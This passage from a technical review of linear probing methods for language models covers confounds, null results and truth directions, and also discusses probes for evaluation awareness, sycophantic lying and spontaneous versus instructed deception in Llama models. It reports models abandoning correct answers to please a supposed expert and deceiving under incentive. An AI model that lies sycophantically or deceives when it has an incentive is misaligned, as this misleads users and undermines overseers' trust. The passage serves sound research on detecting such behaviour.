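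They also compared the probe's scores with what the models wrote. Another language model rated how clearly each response to 1,000 MASK prompts showed awareness of a test, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses got the lowest rating. The correlation between these ratings and the probe's scores stayed below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no higher than for random directions. Some of this weakness is expected, because all the prompts came from one benchmark and very few responses mentioned a test, so neither score varied much.

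Whether a probe for "evaluation awareness" is right also depends on what the term means. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) grades models' written reasoning with a guide that separates believing that a question resembles a test item from believing that the user is testing the model. Only the second belief is clearly about the model's own situation. Someone doing practice questions at home has the first belief but not the second. If evaluation awareness means the first belief, Devbunova's standard probe may have been right about the rewritten chat requests, since they did resemble exam questions.

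A more convincing experiment would put the same requests in both formats, add matched statements about who is asking and why, and test the probe on sources that were not in its training data. Even then, a probe that responded to the words "AI evaluator" would pass, so the test prompts would need to imply an evaluation in different words.

### Predicting activations from features

The encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability* reverses the usual direction and predicts the activations from a list of features. It addresses the common problem of a probe detecting a correlated feature instead of the intended one. For example, many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may be detecting which word it is.

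The method fits a linear regression from all the features to the activations and measures the unexplained variance,

$$\mathrm{UV}=1-R^2=\frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}},$$

where $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of squared prediction errors and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total variation in the activations. The researchers then remove one group of features, refit the regression and see how much the unexplained variance rises. The rise is what that group contributes beyond all the others. If part of speech adds nothing once the regression has the words, removing it will make no difference, however easy it is to decode.

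In BERT and two versions of a speech model, removing grammatical features increased the unexplained variance even when word vectors remained. The activations therefore contained grammatical information that the word vectors could not linearly explain. Removing the word vectors had a larger effect in all three models.

The method also measures the contributions of different features on a common scale. In the basic speech model, speech sounds contributed more to the activations than speaker identity did, although speakers were easier to decode. After the researchers trained the model to recognise speakers, ordinary probes could still decode speech sounds from the top layers. Removing the sound features from the regression barely reduced the variance it explained in those layers, while removing speaker identity left almost all the variance unexplained.

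The encoding probe measures how much of the activation a feature explains, not how much the output depends on it. A feature that explains little variance can still affect the output, because later layers may amplify a small signal. The result also depends on how much detail the researchers use to describe each feature. If two groups of features contain the same information, removing either one has no effect, so the researchers also remove them together. If the confound is perfect, as it was for the three kinds of reasoning, this regression can't separate the variables any better than an ordinary probe can.

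### How a shared confound makes unrelated concepts look alike

Suppose a team studies sarcasm and medical advice. Both sets of examples come from multiple-choice benchmarks, and the neutral texts come from chat logs. Imagine that the activations have three coordinates, for sarcasm, medicine and multiple-choice format:

| Texts | Activation |
|---|---|
| Sarcastic, multiple choice | $(1,0,3)$ |
| Medical, multiple choice | $(0,1,3)$ |
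| Neutral, chat | $(0,0,0)$ |

The difference of means gives $(1,0,3)$ as the direction for sarcasm and $(0,1,3)$ as the direction for medicine. Their cosine similarity is $9/10$, although the model represents the two concepts on separate coordinates. The sarcasm probe scores sarcastic texts 10, medical texts 9 and neutral texts 0. With a threshold of 5, it classifies every medical text as sarcastic and every neutral text as not sarcastic, so it transfers perfectly to the task of telling medical texts from neutral ones.

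If the team uses neutral texts that are also multiple choice, with activation $(0,0,3)$, the directions become $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Their cosine similarity is 0, and the sarcasm probe gives medical and neutral texts the same score.

A text-only classifier would have caught this if the team had put it through the same transfer test. After being trained to separate sarcastic from neutral texts, the classifier could use the answer options to identify medical texts as successfully as the probes did. A control task wouldn't have caught the problem, because the probes succeed without memorising anything.

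A discrimination test between sarcasm and medicine avoids this confound, since both sets have the same format. But if the sarcastic texts were multiple choice and the medical ones were chat, a probe could separate them by format alone, and two concepts with a shared representation would look distinct.

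## Experiments that test whether two concepts can be told apart

Few published studies run a discrimination test on matched data. More often, researchers infer whether a network distinguishes two concepts by comparing the concepts' directions or the distances between two groups of activations. Training a classifier on the same activations can lead to a different conclusion.

### Logical validity and plausibility

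An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid (assuming canines exist), although its conclusion is false. People often accept an argument because they agree with its conclusion, and language models make the same mistake. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) investigates the cause in ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

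They used 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Half had true conclusions and half had false ones. In one task the model read a syllogism and replied "valid" or "invalid". In the other it read a single statement and replied "true" or "false", which served as the measure of plausibility. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B called these shares of the syllogisms valid:

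| Argument | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 32.5% | 2.0% |

The model is clearly biased, but it doesn't treat validity and plausibility as one property. If it did, the two rows would be the same.

To find each concept's direction, the researchers took the activation at the last token before the answer. They grouped activations by the answer the model gave, not the correct answer. The validity direction is the mean activation for "valid" answers minus the mean for "invalid" answers, and the plausibility direction is the mean for "true" answers minus the mean for "false" answers.

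In the two models they examined most closely, the cosine similarity between these directions was 0.48 to 0.64, averaged over the layers where steering worked well. For comparison, they built directions that separate harmful from harmless requests and broader from narrower terms. These were far less similar to the validity direction, with cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.13.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then steered the models on each task with the other task's direction, always pushing against the model's original answer. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one late layer where this flipped more than 75% of the answers. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it flipped about half. They conclude that the models conflate validity with plausibility because the two directions are so closely aligned.

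However, the shared component may represent the answer instead of either concept. In a late layer, the activation at the last token largely determines the next word. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, and "invalid" and "false" both express disapproval. A direction for approval would therefore appear in both differences, and changing the activation along it would flip both kinds of judgment, even if the model had computed validity and plausibility separately in earlier layers. The control tasks also offer two answers, but "hypernym" and "hyponym" (the words for broader and narrower terms) don't express approval and disapproval, and "harmful" and "harmless" do so only loosely at best. A better control would have the model answer with arbitrary letters whose meanings change from prompt to prompt.

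Grouping arguments by the model's answers also mixes some plausibility into the validity direction. Given the accuracies above, about two-thirds of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had true conclusions, compared with just over a third of those it called invalid. This imbalance can't explain most of the similarity between the directions, because step-by-step reasoning nearly removes it and the directions remain about as similar. But it does weaken another of the study's findings, that models with more similar directions were more biased (p = 0.017, from 57 combinations of model and prompt). A more biased model produces groups that differ more in plausibility, which would make its directions more similar.

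Experiments with step-by-step reasoning also show that similar directions aren't enough to produce the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the bias as the average accuracy gap between arguments whose conclusions point to the right answer and those whose conclusions point to the wrong one. Reasoning cut this gap from 35 to 10 percentage points in Qwen2.5-32B, but across the ten models it didn't significantly change how similar the directions were.

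### Hate speech and distances between groups

*Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) compares groups of activations without training a classifier. It uses 100 sentences per class and averages each sentence's final-layer activations over its tokens. Its main measure is the average cosine distance between sentences from different classes, divided by the average distance between sentences from the same class. A ratio of 1 means the classes aren't separated by this measure.

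| Classes | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hate speech and other speech | 1.012 | 1.012 |

The hate speech and the other speech came from one collection of tweets about the 2020 US election, so differences in platform or period couldn't separate them. Ponde and colleagues conclude that the models' representations carry no reliable signal of the class, although they say poor separation doesn't make classification impossible.

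The second statement is right, because a ratio near 1 says very little about whether a classifier would succeed. Cosine distance behaves like the squared distance between vectors of equal length. If two classes have the same covariance $\Sigma$ and means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the ratio of average squared distances is

$$1+\frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}.$$

The denominator adds up variation in every direction, including those unrelated to hate speech. Suppose activations in each class have 1,000 independent, normally distributed coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and the class means differ by 5 in one of them. The ratio is 2,025/2,000, or about 1.012, yet a threshold on that one coordinate classifies 99.4% of examples correctly. The observed ratio could also come from classes that no probe can separate.

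Ponde and colleagues also tested whether the two classes varied in different ways, by comparing their covariance matrices with those of randomly relabelled tweets. The difference was significant for GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.025) but not for BERT (p = 0.130). When they added a prompt asking the model to classify the text, neither difference was significant. They used 50 dimensions, so each covariance matrix had 1,275 separate entries to estimate from 100 tweets, and the test could easily miss a real difference. The one significant result is weak evidence that GPT-OSS-20B separates the classes.

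The academic topics make a poor positive control because texts about Shakespeare and computer science differ in nearly every content word, whereas a hateful tweet may differ from a harmless one in a single phrase. Averaging over tokens dilutes the effect of that phrase. Comparing tweets by supporters of the two candidates, drawn from the same set, would have been a closer control. The obvious next step is to train one logistic regression on the activations and another on word counts. Even word counts might do fairly well, since some of the tweets labelled as hate speech contain swear words or insults, while the other tweets include "Yay! Voted today!"

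### Counting failed logins

An experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, trained a classifier on this distinction. The model read about 4,000 invented sessions on a login page where three failed attempts lock the account permanently and logging out resets the count. The transcripts never give the current state, and the third failure produces the same error message as the first two, so counting the failures is the only way to determine that the account is locked.

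A linear probe identified which of six states the session was in with 88.6% accuracy. A classifier given only the transcript's words reached 76.9%, and always guessing the most common state would give 20%. In some sessions, the same events lead to different states depending on their order. The probe scored 80.8% on these sessions, while no method could exceed 60.4% without using order. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the sequence of events.

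The exception was the difference between two failures and a locked account. In the sessions where order mattered, the probe's accuracy at distinguishing these two states was 50.8%, and it was not meaningfully higher at any layer. With different wording and the rules stated at the start, accuracy was only 56%. The experimenters concluded that the model doesn't store the count.

This null result is more convincing than the one for hate speech because the same kind of probe succeeded on other states at the same positions, but it only covers linear probes in one small model. Accuracy also seems to depend on the position in the session. Immediately after the latest failed attempt, the probe correctly classified 82% of the "two failures" cases and 59% of the "locked" ones, an average of about 70%. After several uneventful turns, it classified 10% and 96% correctly, an average of 53%. Some of the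 higher accuracy just after an attempt may come from sessions where the number of events reveals the answer, but the activations at that point may also contain information about the count that later activations lack.

The experimenters took the shift towards "locked" to mean that the model had become more certain the account was locked. The shift could instead come from the probe's training data. A locked account stays locked, so long quiet stretches probably follow a lock more often than they follow a second failure, and a probe can learn that pattern even if the model's certainty doesn't change. The experimenters could investigate this directly by asking the model whether the user may try to log in again. To answer correctly, the model would have to represent the count of failed logins at some point in its computation.

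### Two concepts on one axis

A small text classifier, built as a puzzle for students of interpretability, shows what a linear probe can miss. The network detects eight properties of a short text, including whether it mentions food or a country, each with more than 95% accuracy. Linear probes on one hidden layer, with 64 numbers per activation, detected seven of the properties with an AUROC of at least 0.995. The linear probe for countries scored 0.487, but a small neural network trained on the same activations scored 0.987.

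The network encodes both food and countries along a single direction. A text's position $z$ on this axis is positive if the text mentions food and negative if it doesn't. The position is close to zero if the text mentions a country and far from zero otherwise. The square $z^2$ alone detects countries with an AUROC of 0.976. A linear probe can't use $z^2$, because texts without a country lie at both ends of the axis.

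Food and countries were statistically independent in the data, so the network wasn't using a correlation between them. Two concepts can therefore share a direction and remain fully distinguishable. Researchers who removed the direction and found that the network lost both abilities would be wrong to infer that it confuses food with countries.

The puzzle's designers chose this network because it has a hidden property, so it doesn't show how often ordinary language models have one. But training a nonlinear probe on the login activations would take little compute, and without one we can't conclude from the 50.8% result that those activations have no similarly hidden property.

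### Concepts that defeat both kinds of probe

A nonlinear probe can't recover information that researchers discard before training it. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compares 19 ways to combine the activations of a passage's tokens into one vector, such as averaging them or keeping only the last. The benchmark covers 17 concepts and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Agarwal trained the probes for each concept on 1,400 passages, most of them 300 to 500 tokens long.

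Linear probes stayed near chance on five concepts: causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and the density of negations. A two-layer neural network trained on averaged activations scored 0.008 to 0.18 AUROC lower than the linear probe. Agarwal concludes that these concepts are "representation-limited", meaning that the low scores come from the models' representations rather than the probe. As further support, an attribution method that gives more weight to the most relevant tokens also stayed near chance on several of them.

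An 8-billion-parameter model very likely represents the word "because". For these five concepts, a rule-based program made the negative examples by removing or replacing marker words in the positive ones. The two versions of a passage may therefore differ in only a few words out of several hundred, and averaging across tokens nearly erases the difference. A probe applied to each token separately would probably find the markers easily. The neural network probe's lower score also suggests overfitting, which is a limitation of the probe and its training set.

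Pairing the passages could also lower the scores. If cross-validation put a passage in the training set and its rewritten twin in the test set, a probe that relied on subject matter would tend to give the twin the wrong label. This would push accuracy towards chance or below it, whatever the model represents.

The benchmark also describes the five concepts inconsistently. It lists legal formality and negation density among the concepts where the neural network beat the linear probe by at least 0.03 on Llama and Gemma, but also among the five where the neural network did worse.

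Its main result is that, for concepts of medium difficulty, the best pooling method beat the common choice of using the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 AUROC. A null result with one pooling method may therefore not hold with another.

### Could the probe have read the information at all?

*Before the Choice* shows how to investigate a failed probe. A language model, Gemma-4-31B, read a description of a map in which two actions lead along separate paths to rewards, and had to choose the better action. The researcher wanted to know whether the activation just before the answer contained the second state on the path that the model did not choose.

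The preregistered probe had to pick this state from six labels, and it succeeded on a pair of related maps only if it was right on both. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 2.8% expected from independent guessing. A baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

The researcher then tested the probe on an easier task, identifying states that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen action, and it failed at that too. The probe compared the activation with each label's input embedding, which is the vector for the label's tokens before the first layer. This comparison didn't work for arbitrary labels. Simple linear probes on the same kind of activation could identify the model's choice with at least 97% accuracy. The original failure was therefore not evidence about the unchosen path.

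When the researcher replaced the input embeddings with activations recorded where the model read each label, the probe's success rate rose substantially, to about 69% of pairs. This result was also uninformative, because only two states lay two steps along the map, one on each path, so a decoder could find the chosen state and then pick the other. A decoder that did this succeeded on 82% of pairs.

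In the redesigned experiment, the unchosen path forked. One branch led to a reward and the other to a dead end, and a second version of the map swapped them. The chosen path and the vectors for the two candidate labels stayed the same. A decoder that used only those vectors and the model's choice had to give the same answer for both maps, so it could be right at most half the time.

The first run scored 47.9%, but the researcher didn't report this as a null result because a positive control had failed. In that control, the probe had to pick out a state on the chosen path from 12 candidates with at least 80% accuracy, but it reached only 39.9%. The researcher added 3,000 maps and used the control task to select a better layer. On new maps, the probe then scored 88.6% on this control and 75.6% on a second control, which tested whether it could identify how the chosen path continued. For the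 unchosen path, it scored 52.1%, with a 95% interval from 48.0% to 55.7% (p = 0.18).

The researcher also corrected the chance level. They had originally assumed that a decoder with no information would be right on both maps 25% of the time. But the correct answer differs between the two maps, so if the decoder's two guesses also always differ, it will be right on both half the time and wrong on both the other half. In simulations of this case, the original test gave a false positive every time. The corrected test compares the accuracy on each map separately with 50%.

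This null result is the best supported among these studies, but it is narrow. The interval includes an accuracy of 55%. Accuracy rose to 70.3% when the lines that differed between the maps came before the candidate labels, so the probe could use information about the unchosen path in at least one arrangement of the prompt. Both positive controls concern the chosen path, which the model needs for its answer and may store in a more accessible form.

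### Splitting the data in half

Researchers who compare directions need to know how much a direction would change if they collected the data again. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured this for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as warmth and coldness. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, and the researchers used the difference between the two sides' average activations as the direction.

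Some directions were very similar. In Qwen3-8B, the directions for warmth against coldness and empathy against indifference had a cosine similarity of 0.943, an angle of about 19 degrees. To test whether this gap was only estimation noise, the researchers split each concept's stories in half and computed a direction from each half. The two directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.994 to 0.995, an angle of about 6 degrees. After adjusting for the size of the full dataset, the researchers found that every concept in three models was at least 2.4 times as far from its nearest neighbour as noise would explain.

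This comparison would have failed with less data. Two estimates of the same concept's direction had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47 when each came from 8 stories per side, and 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 per side. Even with 128, two estimates of one concept's direction differ more than the directions for warmth and empathy do.

Noise also makes related concepts look less related. If two independent estimates of the same direction have a cosine of $r$, and the true cosine between two concepts is $c$, the measured cosine will be about $rc$. With 8 stories per side, warmth and empathy would have a measured cosine of about 0.4, and a researcher might report that the model represents them largely separately. Noise affects classification much less. Directions from 8 stories separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93.

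*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained probes for six moral concepts, including care, fairness and loyalty. Each probe separated sentences about one concept from matched neutral sentences. The average cosine between the probes' directions was 0.22 to 0.27, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as evidence against both a single "moral" direction and six unrelated ones. The overlap could also reflect emotional intensity, as the paper acknowledges.

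Each moral probe had 2,049 parameters and 32 training pairs, so the true similarities may be considerably higher than the measured ones. The study checks stability by resampling the training pairs and comparing each new direction with the original. A resampled set contains about 63% of the original pairs, so this comparison will overstate how stable the direction would be with new data. Training probes on separate halves of the pairs would avoid the overlap, but each probe would then have only 16 pairs.

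The same study tested for a division that moral psychologists have proposed, between concepts that protect individuals and concepts that bind groups, and found no evidence of it. But six concepts can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10 and no result could have been significant at the 5% level, a limitation stated in the study.

Split halves detect random error but not systematic error. Both halves of the warmth stories come from the same authors and follow the same one-sentence description, so any quirk that comes from the authors or the description will appear in both. Scherbakov and colleagues used two language models as authors, and the median cosine between directions from one author's stories and directions from the other's was about 0.87. Changing the author thus typically moved a direction further than changing the concept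 from warmth to empathy. The study shows that the two sets of stories produce reliably different directions. To show that the model distinguishes warmth from empathy, researchers would need to train a probe to separate warmth stories from empathy stories and test it on stories by a new author.

The login experimenters applied a similar check to their probe's mistakes. They trained two new probes on separate halves of the data and compared them on cases where the original had confused "two failures" with "locked". The new probes agreed with each other in only 34% of these cases, although the original probe had been 79 to 93% confident in its wrong answers. If the model had clearly encoded the wrong count, both probes should have read the same wrong answer. The low agreement is good evidence against describing these mistakes as the model's false beliefs. The model could still encode the count,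 because two probes would also disagree if the signal were too faint or too complicated to learn from half the data.

### What a convincing null result would need

The table checks these null results against four of the conditions for a convincing one. None of them meets all four.

| Null result | Positive control | Layers and tokens | Nonlinear probe | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Much easier topics | Final layer, average over tokens | No classifier at all | None for the ratio |
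| Failed logins | Other login states | All layers, after each event | No | None given |
| Five concepts in PoolBench | Easier concepts | Three layers, 19 pooling methods | Yes, on averaged activations | About ±0.03 AUROC |
| Unchosen path | Two states on the chosen path | One selected layer, last token | No, apart from products with label vectors | 48.0% to 55.7% |

The positive control is the hardest to get right because it has to resemble the target closely, as the macaque recordings showed. For the login experiment, the researchers could add the number of failed attempts to each error message, then probe at the same later tokens as before. If a probe could distinguish two failed attempts from a locked account only when the messages included the number, the method could clearly detect a count, and the probe's original failure would be much better evidence that the model hadn't kept one.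 If the probe failed in both cases, the researchers would need a better probe before drawing any conclusion about the model.

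## Experiments that train a probe on one concept and test it on another

Researchers have run many transfer tests, the counterpart of cross-classification in neuroscience, on probes for truth. If a probe trained to score false statements about cities higher than true ones does the same for statements about chemistry, falsehood shifts the activations the same way along the probe's direction in both subjects. Researchers usually take this as a sign that the model has one representation of truth. If the probe's accuracy on chemistry is near chance, they tend to conclude that the model represents truth separately in each subject.

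Both conclusions can be wrong. Many directions can separate a probe's training data, and training may pick one that mixes a component common to both concepts with components specific to the first. Transfer can then fail if the specific components vary for unrelated reasons in the new data and outweigh the common one. Good transfer can come from a confound present in both datasets, as it did with sarcasm and medical advice, or from one component that the concepts share even though other components distinguish them.

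### The dispute over truth directions

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models have linear directions separating true from false statements, and that these directions often work on new datasets. Garg later compared their transfer scores with those of text-only classifiers trained on the same statements. After training on statements about cities and their negations, probes on two Llama-2 models classified negated statements about translations with 96% and 99% accuracy. The text-only classifier scored 50%, so simple wording cues don't explain this transfer.

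Wording may explain some of the failures. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the text classifier got every one wrong, presumably because a large first number makes a "larger than" statement likely to be true and a "smaller than" statement likely to be false. The probe on the smaller Llama-2 model was right only 7% of the time, which suggests that it had learned much the same cue as the text classifier. If the model represented the two comparisons separately, the probe's accuracy should have been near 50%.

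Negation became the main point of contention, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained such failures with two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate the two, so it learns a mixture of them. Orgad and colleagues, among others, found more cases where probes trained on one task failed on another, and argued that models have "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

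Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed the negation failures to the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics in eight Llama models and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. By that measure, the probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

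The weaker models may also have a general direction that a probe trained only on affirmative statements doesn't find. The 96% accuracy on negated translations came from Llama-2-13B, with a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements. Bao and colleagues' success criterion is also lenient, since an AUROC slightly above 0.5 may be due to chance.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

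Ying and colleagues set out to reconcile the conflicting results. They collected statements of five kinds:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, in which a reply says whether a described action is wrong

A language model wrote the first four kinds, about 1,200 statements of each, and made the false ones by altering true ones. Adding "not" was only one of several ways it altered them, so a probe can rely less on that word to identify false statements.

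They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, Llama-3.3-70B first answered science and mathematics questions, then saw each one again with a biography of a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the expert's. In the matching honest cases, the expert preferred the model's original answer. For expectation-inverted lying, they prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user was then expecting a false statement, so a true one counted as a lie.

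The researchers trained logistic regression probes on activations from layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the reply. Each probe reached an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the concept it was trained on, but scores varied much more when the probes were tested on other concepts.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any one kind of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
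| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

The probe in the last row partly tracks literal truth, but with the labels reversed, so it hasn't simply failed to transfer. Reversing its scores would raise its AUROC from 0.28 to 0.72.

A single linear probe trained on all the datasets, including three from earlier work on deception, did about as well on each as the best probe trained on one dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists but that training on one dataset at a time fails to find it.

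### What a joint probe can establish

A joint probe could succeed even if the model represented two kinds of lying completely separately. Suppose factual lies vary only along the first coordinate of the activations and sycophantic lies only along the second:

| Reply | Activation | Factual probe $(1,0)$ | Joint probe $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual lie | $(1,0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Factual truth | $(-1,0)$ | −1 | −1 |
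| Sycophantic lie | $(0,1)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Sincere agreement | $(0,-1)$ | 0 | −1 |

The factual probe gives sycophantic and sincere replies the same score, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. The joint probe classifies everything correctly by adding two unrelated signals. The 8,192 coordinates allow many such sums.

Ying and colleagues mention this possibility. They define a truth direction by what it can classify, and in that sense a general direction clearly exists. The joint probe doesn't show that the model computes or uses one signal for all these kinds of truth. A better test would be to leave one kind out of training and test the probe on it. A probe trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethical reached only 0.62 on sycophantic lying in the 70-billion-parameter chat model, which suggests that the joint probe needed examples of sycophantic lying in its training data.

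The joint probe rules out an arrangement in which the activations contain only one coordinate for literal truth and another for the instruction to be dishonest. In that arrangement, moving along the truth coordinate would change a linear probe's score by the same amount with or without the instruction. But the joint probe has to score true statements as honest without the instruction and as lies with it. The activations must therefore contain something more, such as a signal that a statement goes against what the prompt calls for.

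The sycophancy labels also have two possible meanings. The model agrees with the user in both the dishonest and the honest cases, which differ in whether it had originally given the user's answer. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting that the user is wrong, without detecting the model's insincerity.

### Isolating general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues used a two-stage procedure to find directions at both extremes. In the first stage, they trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. Repeating this gave a series of perpendicular directions that each worked on every dataset. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a dataset about concealing insider trading.

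They next removed directions that worked for groups of datasets, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth. In the second stage, they trained probes on one dataset at a time, using only what remained of the activations. These probes were still accurate on their own datasets but mostly near chance on the others.

Definitional and empirical truth therefore each have directions specific to them, even though their original probes transferred to each other almost perfectly. Ordinary probe training doesn't favor these directions when a more general one separates the training data just as well. Good transfer shows only that the probe detects something common to both datasets.

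The specific directions may not represent kinds of truth, though. A direction that works only on fictional statements could instead detect how the language model that generated them tended to alter facts about fiction. The researchers acknowledge that their generated statements may contain such quirks. Writing a second set of fictional statements by another method would help distinguish the two explanations.

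In another experiment, Ying and colleagues erased the information that linear probes could use to detect one kind of truth, then retrained probes for the others. The new probes still worked on their own datasets but failed to transfer to some of the others. The researchers concluded that most directions are shared by several kinds of truth, but not all. They call this mixture of general, partly general and specific directions a spectrum.

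The transfer results also changed with training. In the base versions of two Llama models, before they were trained as assistants, the probe trained on four kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions it reached only 0.62 and 0.59. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the evidence is thin because the comparison doesn't test whether the shift affects behaviour. In two pairs of Qwen models, the difference in alignment appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily, so it depends partly on how they fit the probe.

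### Steering with truth directions

To test whether models use these directions, the researchers added them to layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05, increasing the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 5%, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07, reducing those odds by about 7%.

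Ying and colleagues infer that the model uses specific directions and may not use the general one. However, the questions were all factual, which favours directions derived from facts. The general direction also reflected sycophancy data, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The result is therefore weak evidence that the general direction plays no part in truthfulness elsewhere. Steering on the sycophancy questions would be a fairer test.

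### Why a plain cosine can mislead

Some of the evidence for separate notions of truth came from cosines. Azizian and colleagues found that truth probes for different tasks were nearly perpendicular. Ying and colleagues replaced the plain cosine with one weighted by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}.$$

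This measure, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, gives little weight to directions in which the activations barely vary. Such directions are common, since the activations had 8,192 coordinates but fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2=0.98$), compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

The two measures can disagree completely, as four activations in two dimensions show. Probe A has weights $(1,10)$ and probe B has weights $(1,-10)$.

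| Activation | Statement | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(10,\,0.1)$ | false | 11 | 9 |
| $(10,\,-0.1)$ | false | 9 | 11 |
| $(-10,\,0.1)$ | true | −9 | −11 |
| $(-10,\,-0.1)$ | true | −11 | −9 |

The plain cosine is $(1-100)/101=-0.98$, which makes the probes look almost opposite. But both classify every statement correctly. The variances of the two coordinates are 100 and 0.01, and the covariance between them is zero, so the weighted cosine is

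$$\frac{100\times1\times1+0.01\times10\times(-10)}{100\times1^2+0.01\times10^2}=\frac{99}{101}=0.98.$$

The large weights on the second coordinate dominate the plain cosine but hardly affect the scores. Conversely, probes with weights $(0.1,1)$ and $(-0.1,1)$ have a plain cosine of 0.98 but a weighted cosine of −0.98, and their AUROCs on these four activations are 1 and 0.

The weighted cosine predicts transfer because it is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Its numerator, $w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B$, is the covariance between those scores. If probe B separates the test data well and probe A's scores correlate strongly with B's, A will usually separate it well too.

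Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, worked out why the relationship is nearly a straight line. Let $s$ be the gap between the two classes' average scores on probe A, divided by the typical spread of scores within a class. For balanced classes with normally distributed scores,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \cos_\Sigma\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}},$$

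where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the approximation requires the best possible probe to separate the classes very well. As $s$ goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the weighted cosine goes from 0 to 0.45 to 0.71 and the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.76 to 0.92. Both curves flatten at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

The follow-up found $R^2$ values of at least 0.93 across three models and 24 datasets, including gender classification and standard language benchmarks. On those benchmarks, the plain cosine explained only 6% of the variation. The relationship was weaker ($R^2=0.79$) when the reference direction was a difference of class means, which many cosine comparisons use.

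The 98% figure isn't evidence about how models represent truth, because the relationship holds for such different concepts. The weighted cosine also requires labelled data from the second concept to train the reference probe, and researchers could use that data to measure transfer directly. The weighted cosine is most useful as a warning that plain cosines can mislead, since probes with perpendicular weights can make almost the same predictions.

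### Spontaneous and instructed deception

As in brain imaging, transfer can work better in one direction than in the other. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the instructed setting, the prompt included an instruction to deceive or to be honest. In the spontaneous setting, the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction.

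| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98.0% | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93.4% | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89.3% | 0.918 |

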